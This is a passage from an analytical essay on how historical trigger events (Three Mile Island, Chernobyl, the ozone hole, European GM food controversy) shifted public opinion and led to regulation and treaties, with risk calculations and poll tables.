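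Harold Denton, the NRC engineer whom President Carter sent to the plant, regained some trust by admitting what he did not know. In a survey that summer, 57 per cent of households found the NRC's information useful, the same share as for the governor's. Only 11 per cent found the utility's information useful, and 60 per cent called it "totally useless". People seem to have been able to accept bad news from an official whose story did not keep changing.

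*The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-meltdown and a utility that covers it up, opened in more than 600 American cinemas on 16 March, 12 days before the accident. In one scene a physicist warns that a meltdown could make an area "the size of Pennsylvania" permanently uninhabitable. One of the NRC officials who spoke to reporters on the Friday had to add that the chance of an accident like the one in the film was "essentially zero". The film gave people a story and a vocabulary for the news, but it opened too close to the accident for polls to separate the film's effect on opinion from the accident's.

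### How much a harmless meltdown revealed

The accident had a large signal value. The government had published a prediction, so it is possible to estimate roughly how much the accident should have revealed about future danger.

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction. The team traced the chains of failures that could lead to a melt and combined the probabilities of the individual failures.

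American commercial reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years by 1975 without a melt. If about 60 reactors ran on average over the next three and a half years, they added about 210 more. On a round figure of 400 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melt by the time of the accident was:

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^400 ≈ 0.02, or 2 per cent

The chance was 0.4 per cent at the low end of the study's uncertainty range and 9.5 per cent at the high end. A core melt so early was therefore possible but unlikely under the official estimate.

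Now suppose that someone in 1978 was 90 per cent confident in the estimate and gave a 10 per cent chance to a rate ten times higher. The accident would have been about nine times as likely at the higher rate, so this person should have ended up roughly undecided between the two:

| Chance of a melt per reactor-year | Chance of at least one melt in 400 reactor-years | Belief before the accident | Belief after |
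|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 2% | 90% | 50% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 18% | 10% | 50% |

For a country with 100 reactors, this person's estimate of the chance of a core melt in a given year would have risen from about 1 in 105 to about 1 in 36. The calculation does not include the amount of radiation released, because a melt that hurt nobody was as much evidence about how often cores melt as one that killed thousands.

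The harmless outcome was weak evidence about what happens after a melt, because it would have been likely even if melts were far more dangerous than the study assumed. Rasmussen's team put the chance of an accident that quickly killed ten or more people at 1 in 3 million per reactor-year, or about one melt in 150. If the true figure had been one melt in ten, a single melt would still have had a 90 per cent chance of killing fewer than ten people. The condition of the plant was better evidence. The reactor vessel and the building around it both held, although the team had expected molten fuel to eat through the concrete floor eventually.

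The calculation has several weaknesses. It relies on invented starting beliefs, and a person who began 99 per cent confident in the official figure would have ended about 92 per cent confident. It treats all reactors as alike, but the study had examined only two, neither designed by Babcock and Wilcox. It also counts a partial melt as a full one. Nobody knew in 1979 that the fuel had melted, so people were reacting to severe damage whose extent they could only guess.

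The official estimate had also been questioned before the accident. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, an NRC-published history of the study, recounts how a review panel in 1978 praised the study's methods but concluded that it had understated its uncertainties. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the accident. People who already distrusted the figure had less to learn from the accident. The estimate still had defenders afterwards. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in *Nuclear Technology*, compared the estimate with a larger body of experience that included foreign and US Navy reactors, and concluded that the study had not necessarily understated its error bounds by much. Adding reactor-years without a core melt makes a single core melt less surprising, provided the reactors are similar enough to count together.

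### American opinion in 1979

The usual claim is that the accident turned Americans against nuclear power. The polls point to a smaller and less lasting change:

| Poll | Question | Before: for / against | April 1979: for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times–CBS | More nuclear plants | 69 / 21 (July 1977) | 46 / 41 |
| New York Times–CBS | A plant in your community | 55 / 33 (July 1977) | 38 / 56 |
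| Harris | More nuclear plants | 57 / 31 (October 1978) | 52 / 42 |

The first row shows a larger fall, of 23 points, but its polls were almost two years apart. Harris, which had asked its question only six months before the accident, found that support fell by 5 points and opposition rose by 11. With samples of about 1,000 people, the fall in support would be barely outside the margin of error, but the rise in opposition is harder to dismiss.

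An old baseline can mislead even more on the question of a local plant. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reports that in October 1978 Harris found 56 per cent opposed to a plant in their community and 35 per cent in favour, almost exactly what the New York Times and CBS found after the accident. Different pollsters' results are not perfectly comparable, but most of the change from the old baseline seems to have happened before the accident.

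Support for new nuclear plants fluctuated across repeated Harris polls. According to Resources, supporters' lead fell from 26 points to 1 shortly after the accident. The Harris poll in Walker's account gives a lead larger than 1 point, so the size of the initial drop is uncertain. The lead recovered to 19 points by August but disappeared in the autumn, when the official investigation put the accident back in the news. By January 1980 it was 12 points, about half its level before the accident.

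The effect appears larger when people are asked how their own views changed. In a Cambridge Reports poll described in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, 42 per cent said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power. But they were relying on memory, and many of them may already have been opponents.

It is unclear whether the public drew the lesson suggested by the calculation above. In three national polls, between 50 and 75 per cent rejected the idea that the accident was a freak event. Yet when Harris asked how safe nuclear plants were, the share who answered "not so safe" was only 2 points higher than in October 1978. Perhaps many people had already assumed that such accidents could happen, or were reassured by the lack of casualties, but the polls don't show which.

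### New rules and an industry inspectorate

The rules changed more than opinion did. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident within six months. It reported in October 1979 that the equipment would have kept the accident minor if people had not made mistakes. It placed much of the blame for those mistakes on shallow training, confusing control rooms and managers who had ignored earlier problems. The commission also concluded that the NRC, as then organised, could not provide an acceptable level of safety.

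The White House endorsed 38 of the Kemeny commission's 44 recommendations. It rejected the proposal to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, an idea key members of Congress did not support. Carter instead replaced the chairman and gave the position more power. The Kemeny commission had narrowly failed to adopt a proposal to halt new construction permits, but the NRC suspended new permits and operating licences while it decided what to change.

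The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then required better operator training, clearer instruments and more serious emergency planning. It set up an office to study small failures at working plants, so that another failure like the one at Davis-Besse would not go unnoticed. It also expanded its resident inspector programme, begun in 1977, until every plant had at least two inspectors.

The industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979. INPO set operating standards, inspected plants and compared their performance. It had no power to close a plant, but its members had good reason to press one another to improve, because an accident at one company's reactor could damage them all.

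Walker credits these reforms with reducing the risk of another severe accident. He worked for the NRC, which sponsored his book, although he was free to reach his own conclusions. He notes that the sociologist Charles Perrow predicted in 1984 that, without great luck, a severe accident would breach a reactor's containment within a decade, and no American accident did. A decade without a breach is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because such accidents may have been rare even without them.

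### Did the accident end nuclear construction?

American utilities stopped ordering reactors, and the NRC did not approve construction of another until 2012. The dates do not support the understandable view that the Three Mile Island accident was the main cause.

American utilities placed their last reactor order in 1978, the year before the accident. Koomey and Hultman (2011) give the most detailed account in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*. They found that utilities were ordering very few reactors by then and later cancelled every one they had ordered after 1973. Hultman and Koomey (2013) reported that 40 per cent of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

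The boom had been partly artificial. In 1963 General Electric offered to build a plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of $66 million, expecting to lose money but hoping to create a market. Its rival Westinghouse made similar offers, and orders surged later in the decade. Companies then started building larger reactors before they had learned much from earlier ones, in some cases with only a tenth of the design finished.

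Demand for electricity then grew more slowly than utilities had planned for. It had grown by about 7 per cent a year since around 1960, enough to double it in ten years. Growth slowed after the oil shock of 1973 and averaged around 3 per cent from the late 1970s, which adds only about a third in ten years. This left utilities with far too many plants under way. They normally aim for 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than peak demand requires, but by 1975 they had 35 per cent more, and the surplus stayed at 30 per cent or above until at least 1984.

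High interest rates made matters worse, because a utility must borrow for years before a reactor earns anything. A debt compounding at 7 per cent roughly doubles in ten years, while at 15 per cent it quadruples. American rates peaked at around 20 per cent between 1979 and 1981. A 1978 law also allowed independent companies to sell power, which gave utilities an alternative to building large plants themselves.

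Koomey and Hultman accept that the new safety rules after Three Mile Island raised costs and delayed plants already under construction, although they regard part of this as necessary to make reactors safe. The accident also damaged the industry's credibility. Sixty per cent of the cancellations came after the accident, which may have contributed to some of them. But costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, where no comparable accident had occurred.

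By contrast, Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet and held back innovation in nuclear physics, and that the lost reactors could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths by replacing fossil fuels. The early cancellations seriously weaken the claim about reactor growth. Utilities were abandoning their plans well before the accident, so a plan for 1,000 reactors by the year 2000 is a poor guide to what they would have built without it. The accident probably did make a revival harder once demand and interest rates had improved. It is difficult to know how much harder, because Chernobyl happened before any revival could begin.

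### Chernobyl and the reaction in Europe

On 26 April 1986 an explosion and fire destroyed a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The authorities evacuated about 116,000 people and later resettled some 210,000 more. AI Impacts cites a World Health Organization estimate of about 9,000 additional cancer deaths, which other researchers dispute.

The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. On 28 April, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, detected unusually high radiation. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after Swedish officials pressed for an explanation, and then played down the damage. Soviet experts gave a full account to an international meeting in Vienna four months after the explosion. The accident therefore also gave other Europeans evidence that a government might hide a danger that was already reaching them.

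AI Impacts describes the shift in European opinion against nuclear power as dramatic. Italy is the clearest national example. In a referendum in November 1987, between about 72 and 81 per cent of voters chose to repeal each of three provisions: the government's power to impose sites on unwilling towns, payments to towns that accepted plants, and the state electricity company's right to take part in reactor projects abroad. Closing the existing plants was not on the ballot, but politicians treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power altogether, and all of Italy's plants had closed by 1990.

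Other countries reacted differently. The Soviet Union slowed its building programme and promised more openness. France kept its large nuclear industry, while at the end of the century Germany and Sweden were still debating whether to phase theirs out. Fallout alone cannot explain these differences, since it reached all four countries. Sweden's dispute also began before Chernobyl, and Three Mile Island had already intensified it.

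In the United States, Chernobyl seems to have had a more lasting effect on opinion than Three Mile Island. In *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, the sociologist Eugene Rosa summarises the longest series of American polls, describing majority support before Three Mile Island, ambivalence after it, and firm opposition after Chernobyl. In May 1986, 78 per cent of Americans opposed building more plants. In March 1999, 60 per cent were still opposed and 26 per cent were in favour.

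Despite opposition to new plants, 54 per cent of respondents in the May 1986 poll opposed shutting down working reactors, while 41 per cent were in favour. Rosa also found that large majorities still expected nuclear power to be important in the future.

Even this long shift in opinion was not permanent. Bisconti Research (2026), a polling firm, found that 77 per cent of Americans favoured nuclear energy and 23 per cent opposed it. These figures add up to 100 per cent, so they include no undecided people. Only 30 per cent were strongly in favour, but just 5 per cent were strongly opposed, a share that would have been hard to imagine in 1986.

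### Two treaties in five months

The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear body, adopted two treaties on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a government to inform other countries promptly if an accident could send dangerous radiation across its borders. The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency sets out how countries can request and provide help.

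This was unusually fast for a binding agreement, especially during the Cold War. The Soviet Union and the Western powers already belonged to the IAEA, which had technical experts whom both sides trusted and lawyers who could draft a treaty. It had also issued voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting cross-border releases in 1985, so governments had a text to start from. The politics were also favourable, so all three of Kingdon's streams were present. Countries that had received the fallout wanted a duty to warn, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was promoting greater openness.

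The treaties were also fairly easy to accept because they did not require any government to close a reactor or meet a safety standard. A binding convention on the safety of nuclear plants followed only in 1994, and it relied mainly on countries reviewing one another's reports.

Three Mile Island produced no treaty because it gave other governments little to negotiate about. No significant radiation crossed a border, and the investigators found failures that the United States could correct by itself. Foreign governments asked for information, sent observers and reviewed their own plants. The IAEA revised its voluntary safety standards and in 1982 began sending teams to inspect plants, but only when a government invited them.

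Cross-border fallout explains the content of the 1986 treaties well. Sweden had learned of the danger from its own instruments rather than from the Soviet government, and the first treaty requires states to report accidents that could affect other countries. Cross-border harm may also explain why Chernobyl led to treaties and Three Mile Island did not, but two cases cannot prove this, because Chernobyl was also far deadlier and involved a cover-up. A severe accident is not enough by itself, since the one at Fukushima in 2011 led only to a non-binding international plan.

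The American accident did contribute to the international response through INPO, on which the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) was largely modelled. Nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War founded WANO in 1989. Its members inspect one another's plants and share information about failures. Like INPO, it relies on pressure from other operators rather than the force of law.

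## The Antarctic ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

In May 1985 three British scientists reported that the ozone layer over an Antarctic research station was thinning sharply every spring. In September 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut production of the chemicals responsible. Because there had been no accident or evacuation, the case is the standard example of a discovery acting as a trigger event. The dates only partly support the usual account that the discovery of the hole led to the treaty.

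### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The light it blocks can damage crops and cause skin cancer and cataracts.

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are synthetic gases made of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They do not burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing, which made them ideal for refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Because they are so stable, they last for decades and drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks off a chlorine atom. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

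Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone. A loose oxygen atom then removes that atom, freeing the chlorine to react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a harmless compound.

Ozone is especially vulnerable over Antarctica. NOAA (2026), the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, explains that a ring of winds called the polar vortex traps very cold air over the continent, and clouds form in it. Reactions on the cloud particles turn harmless chlorine compounds into forms that sunlight can split. When the sun returns in spring, the chlorine this releases destroys much of the ozone within weeks.

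Scientists did not know about this cloud chemistry before 1985. AI Impacts notes that they had predicted ozone depletion, but they expected a slow worldwide loss, not a sudden collapse over one continent.

### Spray cans and a treaty without limits

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, predicted in *Nature* in June 1974 that CFCs would deplete ozone worldwide. They based the prediction on where CFCs must go and what their chlorine would do there, and had not measured any loss of ozone.

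American consumers reacted before their government did. Spray cans accounted for more than half of the country's CFC use. Richard Benedick, who later led the American negotiators, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the market for CFC sprays fell by nearly two-thirds as people stopped buying them. Consumers could switch easily because pumps, roll-ons and other propellants did the same job, often for less money. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans, and Canada, Norway and Sweden adopted similar bans. This first round of public alarm and regulation came before anyone had observed damage to the ozone layer.

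Attention then faded, much as Downs's cycle predicts. Industry found more uses for CFCs in cooling, foam and electronics, and production began to rise again. The US National Academy of Sciences also lowered its forecast of eventual ozone loss from 16.5 per cent in 1979 to 5–9 per cent in 1982 and 2–4 per cent in 1984.

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) had coordinated ozone research since 1977, and formal diplomatic talks began in 1982. Each side proposed a rule that would require little change from it. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted everyone to ban CFC sprays, which most of them had already done. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, and its producers had capacity to spare.

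The result was the Vienna Convention of 22 March 1985, which committed governments to do research and exchange information but set no limits on CFCs. Before the public had heard of an ozone hole, the conference also asked UNEP to restart talks on limits, with the aim of signing a protocol in 1987.

### The measurements at Halley Bay

Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin worked for the British Antarctic Survey, which had measured ozone at its Halley Bay station since the 1950s. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, and 100 units would form a layer one millimetre thick at sea-level pressure. The October average at Halley Bay fell by more than a third, from around 300 units in the 1960s to below 200 by 1984.

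*Nature* received their paper in December 1984 and published it on 16 May 1985, eight weeks after governments signed the Vienna Convention. AI Impacts therefore cannot be right to list the convention as a result of the discovery.

American satellites had recorded the same low ozone values. The processing software had flagged them as suspect, and scientists were still checking them when the British paper came out. Maps made from the satellite data then showed that the loss covered the whole continent.

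AI Impacts rates the harm from the hole as "significant regionally", citing a forecast of the extra skin cancers that would follow a 10 per cent loss of ozone. The hole had done very little harm by 1985, because it opened over a continent with almost no inhabitants.

The best models had forecast an ozone loss of a few per cent over many decades, but more than a third of the ozone over Halley Bay had disappeared in about ten years. The discovery had large signal value because it gave even people who cared nothing for Antarctica reason to ask what else the models had wrong.

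### Did the hole produce the treaty?

Talks on limiting CFCs opened in Geneva in December 1986, while scientists were still arguing about the cause of the hole. Some blamed chlorine from CFCs. Others thought that changing winds were bringing up air with little ozone, or that a peak in solar activity had produced nitrogen compounds that destroyed ozone. An American expedition led by the chemist Susan Solomon had found evidence for the chlorine explanation that autumn, but specialists in atmospheric motion were not convinced.

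The decisive evidence came from research flights out of southern Chile. As the aircraft entered the hole, its instruments recorded a steep rise in chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the equations above) and an almost simultaneous fall in ozone. The best-known flight took place on 16 September 1987, the day governments signed the protocol in Montreal. The team announced its findings two weeks later. *Protecting the ozone*, an article from the time, describes "heated argument" over what the treaty would achieve, which stopped only when scientists reached their conclusions about the hole that winter.

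Benedick denied that the hole drove the talks. In his account, the negotiators set it aside because nobody could explain it, and relied on models that predicted gradual ozone loss worldwide. Scientists compared these models at a meeting in Würzburg, West Germany, in April 1987 and found that they broadly agreed. He saw Montreal's achievement as governments accepting real costs to prevent a harm that was still theoretical.

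The political scientist Karen Litfin disagreed in *Ozone Discourses* (1994). She argued that although the official assessments left the hole out, it affected the talks by creating a sense of crisis in which precaution seemed sensible. A delegate could accept that the hole proved nothing about CFCs and still be less willing to rely on a forecast of 2 to 4 per cent.

Both accounts have weaknesses. Benedick helped write the treaty and had an interest in presenting it as a triumph of foresight. Litfin's claim is about what people were thinking, which is hard to check, and a delegate interviewed years later already knew that CFCs were to blame.

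The course of the negotiations gives Litfin some support. Largely the same governments, working with the same UN agency, had failed to agree on any limits by March 1985, but two and a half years later they agreed to halve CFC production. But other things had also changed. CFC output was growing again, and a major international assessment in 1986 had made the worldwide forecasts more worrying. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA in 1984, before the discovery, and the settlement required the agency to decide by late 1987 whether to regulate CFCs further.

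Governments would probably have signed some protocol around 1987 even if the ozone hole had not been discovered, since the talks were already scheduled. The discovery probably made the cuts deeper. Nobody can say by how much, but without it a freeze or a modest reduction would have been a natural compromise between the positions of 1985.

### Cancer, costs and trade

The risk of skin cancer, unlike Antarctic chemistry, made the danger personal. The EPA estimated that, without controls, ozone loss would cause more than 150 million extra skin cancer cases and more than 3 million deaths among Americans alive at the time or born before 2075. It based these figures on models of gradual ozone loss, not on the hole.

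They also made the economic case for controls very strong. President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, which was not known for favoring regulation, concluded that the value of the lives saved would far exceed the cost of controls. A fuller EPA analysis, finished after the Montreal talks, valued the treaty's benefits to the United States at about $3,575 billion and its costs at $21 billion. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would have been about $1,373 billion for the same cost.

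Such totals depend on guesses about a century of CFC growth and on the value assigned to the lives of people not yet born. But if the agency had overstated the benefits by a factor of fifty, they would still have exceeded the costs, even for the United States acting alone. The US government therefore had much less reason than usual to wait for other countries.

Some officials still objected. In May 1987 newspapers reported that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, favoured hats, sunglasses and sun cream over a treaty, and the idea met with ridicule. In June the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a strong agreement, and Reagan approved a strong negotiating position. The Option Space, a newsletter that has compared historical warning shots, gives much of the credit to the secretary of state, George Shultz, who found the science convincing.

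UNEP hosted the negotiations, as the International Atomic Energy Agency had done after Chernobyl. UNEP's director, the Egyptian scientist Mostafa Tolba, pressed for deep cuts in CFCs and worked out compromises with small groups of delegates. The Vienna Convention had already settled much of the legal framework, so the negotiators could focus on the size and timing of the cuts.

The protocol froze CFC consumption at its 1986 level from mid-1989 and required cuts from that level of 20 per cent from 1993 and 50 per cent from 1998. Developing countries got ten extra years. Members also had to stop importing CFCs, and later products containing them such as refrigerators, from countries outside the treaty. Without these trade rules, a country could have refused to join and taken over the business that members gave up. As each country joined, the rules left a smaller market for non-members and made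 staying out less attractive.

### When DuPont changed its position

The historical record supports only part of The Option Space's account of the treaty. The Option Space claims that institutions, solutions and political support were nearly all in place when scientists discovered the hole in 1985. The institutions were in place, but there is much less evidence that the solutions and political support were. The Option Space also repeats the popular story that DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs under the name Freon, supported the treaty because it already had profitable substitutes.

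Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, reports that DuPont identified a gas called HFC-134a as a replacement for CFCs in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. HFC-134a contains no chlorine, so it does not destroy ozone. But it cost more to make than CFCs, needed years of safety testing, and did not work with the lubricants in existing refrigerators. DuPont cut back its research on replacements in the early 1980s, when new regulation looked unlikely.

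The company had promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. For the next decade it maintained that no such evidence existed. Smith (1998) divides the company's CFC strategy into three phases, the first lasting from 1975 to 1986.

In September 1986, more than a year after the discovery of the hole and a year before the treaty, DuPont's Freon division changed its position and announced its support for international limits. The division's head, Joseph Glas, set out the new policy in *DuPont Position Statement on the Chlorofluorocarbon–Ozone–Greenhouse Issues* (1986). DuPont endorsed a limit on the growth of CFCs, but not a cut of half. It said that substitutes could be on sale in about five years if regulation gave customers a reason to pay for them.

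The ozone hole seems to have contributed to DuPont's change of position. The environmental writer Peter Montague reported that a DuPont spokesman attributed the change to recent findings about CFCs and the 40 per cent fall in ozone over the South Pole. DuPont may not have given its real reasons, and it also had commercial ones. It had lost sales to the American spray-can ban of 1978 while its European rivals kept selling. The EPA faced a court deadline that could lead to a second set of rules applying only in the United States, whereas a treaty would bind DuPont's foreign competitors too.

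DuPont agreed to a complete phase-out only after the Montreal Protocol was signed. In early March 1988, in a letter quoted by Greenpeace's hostile case study *Du Pont*, it was still telling three senators that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 15 March an international panel reported that ozone had also thinned over the northern hemisphere, where most of the company's customers lived. Nine days later DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. Glas, in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, said the company aimed to stop by the turn of the century and had followed the science throughout.

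Substitutes were still not ready. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that the head of the EPA took the March announcement as a sign that substitutes could be available "in the near future". In September 1988, according to the newspaper's *Du Pont Taking Steps to Protect Endangered Ozone*, Glas called the task "overwhelming" and pointed to more than $135 billion of American equipment. Large-scale production of HFC-134a began only around the end of 1990.

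Industry still had a good deal of influence on the treaty. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, notes that DuPont and its British rival ICI helped to shape their governments' negotiating positions. Maxwell (1997) stresses that some producers stood to gain more from regulation than others, which allowed an alliance of "the green and the greedy". That fits DuPont well if the gain was a market it expected rather than one it already had. In 1988, the head of its Freon division spoke of a "billion-pound market" for substitutes, as quoted by Dialogue Earth.

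In *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, Pielke Jr. argues that technology made political action easier and that politics also encouraged technology. For spray cans in the 1970s, the technology came before the political action. For refrigerators, the treaty mattered more, because chemical companies could see from it that their customers would soon have to buy something else.

### Public opinion and the image of a hole

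There is little evidence about public opinion. Histories of the treaty rely on spray-can sales, votes in Congress and newspaper stories, and no well-known series of polls used the same question about ozone before and after May 1985. The sales figures are good evidence that Americans cared about ozone in the 1970s, but they don't measure the effect of the hole.

The press was slow to report the discovery. *The New York Times* covered it in November 1985, almost six months after the paper appeared, under the headline "Low Ozone Level Found Above Antarctica". Coverage grew with the satellite maps and the expeditions of 1986 and 1987. That timing is consistent with a rise in public concern before Montreal, but it does not establish how large the rise was or whether concern also rose outside the countries that sent the expeditions.

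The ozone "hole" still contains ozone. The term means the area where ozone is below 220 Dobson units, as Kovac (2026) explains in *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*. Even at the lowest point over the South Pole in 2026, NOAA measured 105 units, about a third of the normal amount. Farman and his colleagues had written of "large losses", which is more accurate than "hole" but much less memorable.

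The image of a hole had several advantages over the numbers. People already thought of the ozone layer as a shield, so they could understand a hole in it without explanation. Satellite maps showed the hole's edge and size, so journalists could report each year whether it had grown. People also expect to be able to repair a hole. The Canadian sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued in 2000 that ozone was easier to grasp than climate change because popular culture was full of protective shields and deadly rays.

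The danger behind the image also had most of the qualities that Slovic had linked to fear in his surveys. The radiation was invisible, nobody had agreed to it, and it caused cancer. Yet most of the products to blame were ordinary goods that people could replace without changing how they lived. Frightening hazards rarely have such easy remedies, and this combination probably explains more of the public response than the word "hole" does, though nobody ran an experiment at the time to compare the two. The image also led many people to think, wrongly, that the hole causes global warming.

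### The tightening of 1990 and the recovery

The cuts agreed at Montreal were too small to stop the problem from growing. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, shows why. In the mid-1980s the air contained about 380 parts per trillion of it, and the level was rising by about 17 a year. Roughly 1 per cent of the gas breaks down each year, so about 4 parts were disappearing and new emissions must have been adding about 21:

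21 − 4 = 17 parts per trillion a year

Halving emissions would still have left the level rising by 6 to 7 parts a year. To hold it steady, the world had to cut emissions from 21 parts a year to 4, or by about 80 per cent.

Governments had planned for this by writing regular scientific reviews into the protocol. UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989) combined the first reviews of the science, environmental effects, technology and economics, and set out options that included a complete phase-out of CFCs. In London in June 1990, members agreed to end CFC production in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. The London meeting also created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. This was three years after the treaty, although The Option Space counts the fund among the tools that were ready before the crisis.

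There is a much stronger case that the ozone hole caused the tightening of the Montreal Protocol than that it caused the original treaty. By 1990 scientists had shown that CFCs caused the hole and had found ozone losses over populated countries. DuPont had also accepted a CFC phase-out, and substitutes were nearly ready for sale.

Production of the chemicals has since almost ended. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, reported in November 2026 that members had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. Recovery is slow because the gases already in the air last a long time. The most recent full scientific assessment, from 2022, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* by the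 World Meteorological Organization (WMO), another UN agency. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year can overstate or understate the ozone layer's recovery. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades (WMO, 2026), while NOAA ranked the 2026 hole as the seventh largest in 48 years. The difference was mainly due to weather, since an unusually strong polar vortex in 2026 kept the air cold over a larger area. NOAA reported that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

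The forecast also assumes that governments keep to current policies and that nothing else adds much chlorine. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that space debris and leaks of ozone-depleting chemicals used to make other products, known as feedstocks, could delay recovery by up to a decade. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that members of the protocol discussed feedstocks in November 2025 and postponed a decision.

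## Genetically modified food in Europe, 1996 to 1999

Between 1996 and 1999 much of the European public turned against genetically modified (GM) food, and governments stopped approving new GM products, although nobody had shown that GM food had made anyone ill. People were thinking of a disaster involving British beef.

### From beef to soya

On 20 March 1996 the British health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten people had probably caught a new, fatal brain disease from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. Ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister had offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. Dorrell still told the public that the remaining risk was "likely to be extremely small", according to *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered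 crops*. The disease eventually killed nearly 180 people in Britain.

Two weeks after Dorrell's statement, the European Commission approved imports of soya developed by the American company Monsanto. The plants carried a bacterial gene that let them survive a weedkiller. The first cargoes arrived that November. American exporters had mixed the modified beans with ordinary ones, and much processed food contained soya, so shoppers could not tell whether they were eating the modified kind.

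The next event, unrelated to food, came in February 1997, when scientists in Edinburgh announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep. In *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (2000), the social psychologist George Gaskell describes how press coverage moved within three days from cloning animals for medicine to eugenics and designer babies.

In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, said on television that rats fed on GM potatoes had grown less and had weaker immune systems. The potatoes were experimental and not on sale. The institute suspended him within days, which looked to many people like an attempt to silence him. In February 1999 a group of scientists from several countries publicly supported him. Birks (2000), in *GM Foods*, dates the peak of the British headlines to ten days that month. In June the Royal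 Society, Britain's national academy of science, judged the study too flawed to support any conclusion, but *The Lancet*, a medical journal, still published part of it. Its editor, Richard Horton (2000), wrote that the controversy had exposed larger issues of public trust in science.

British supermarkets began to act before press coverage peaked. In 1998 the small chain Iceland, whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, promised to remove GM ingredients from its own products. Larger chains followed in 1999, and Gaskell thinks they did so mainly to protect their competitive position. The withdrawals seemed to confirm that GM food was dangerous, and people in his focus groups said, "We've been eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us."

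The European Union (EU) approved its last GM products of the decade in 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM food and tracing it through the supply chain. Together they held 30 of the 87 votes in the Council of Ministers, where 26 were enough to deny a product the required majority. The Commission could legally have approved products without that majority, but chose not to. The halt lasted until 2004. Because no new law imposed it, it is known as a "de facto moratorium", and accounts differ on whether it began in 1998 or 1999.

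### What Europeans and Americans told pollsters

Gaskell, Martin Bauer and their colleagues designed questions on biotechnology for the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. The 1999 survey covered 16,082 people, about 1,000 in each country. The question on GM food described "using modern biotechnology in the production of foods", for example to add protein, make them keep longer or change their taste. People said whether they agreed that this was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether it should be encouraged. The examples were all benefits to the consumer, and the new soya offered none of them, so the wording probably made GM food sound more attractive than the products on sale.

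Among people who expressed an opinion, these percentages agreed that GM food should be encouraged:

| Country | 1996 | 1999 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 49 | 21 | −28 |
| Belgium | 57 | 40 | −17 |
| Portugal | 63 | 47 | −16 |
| United Kingdom | 52 | 37 | −15 |
| France | 43 | 28 | −15 |
| Luxembourg | 44 | 29 | −15 |
| Ireland | 57 | 45 | −12 |
| Italy | 51 | 42 | −9 |
| Spain | 66 | 58 | −8 |
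| Finland | 65 | 57 | −8 |
| Netherlands | 59 | 53 | −6 |
| Germany | 47 | 42 | −5 |
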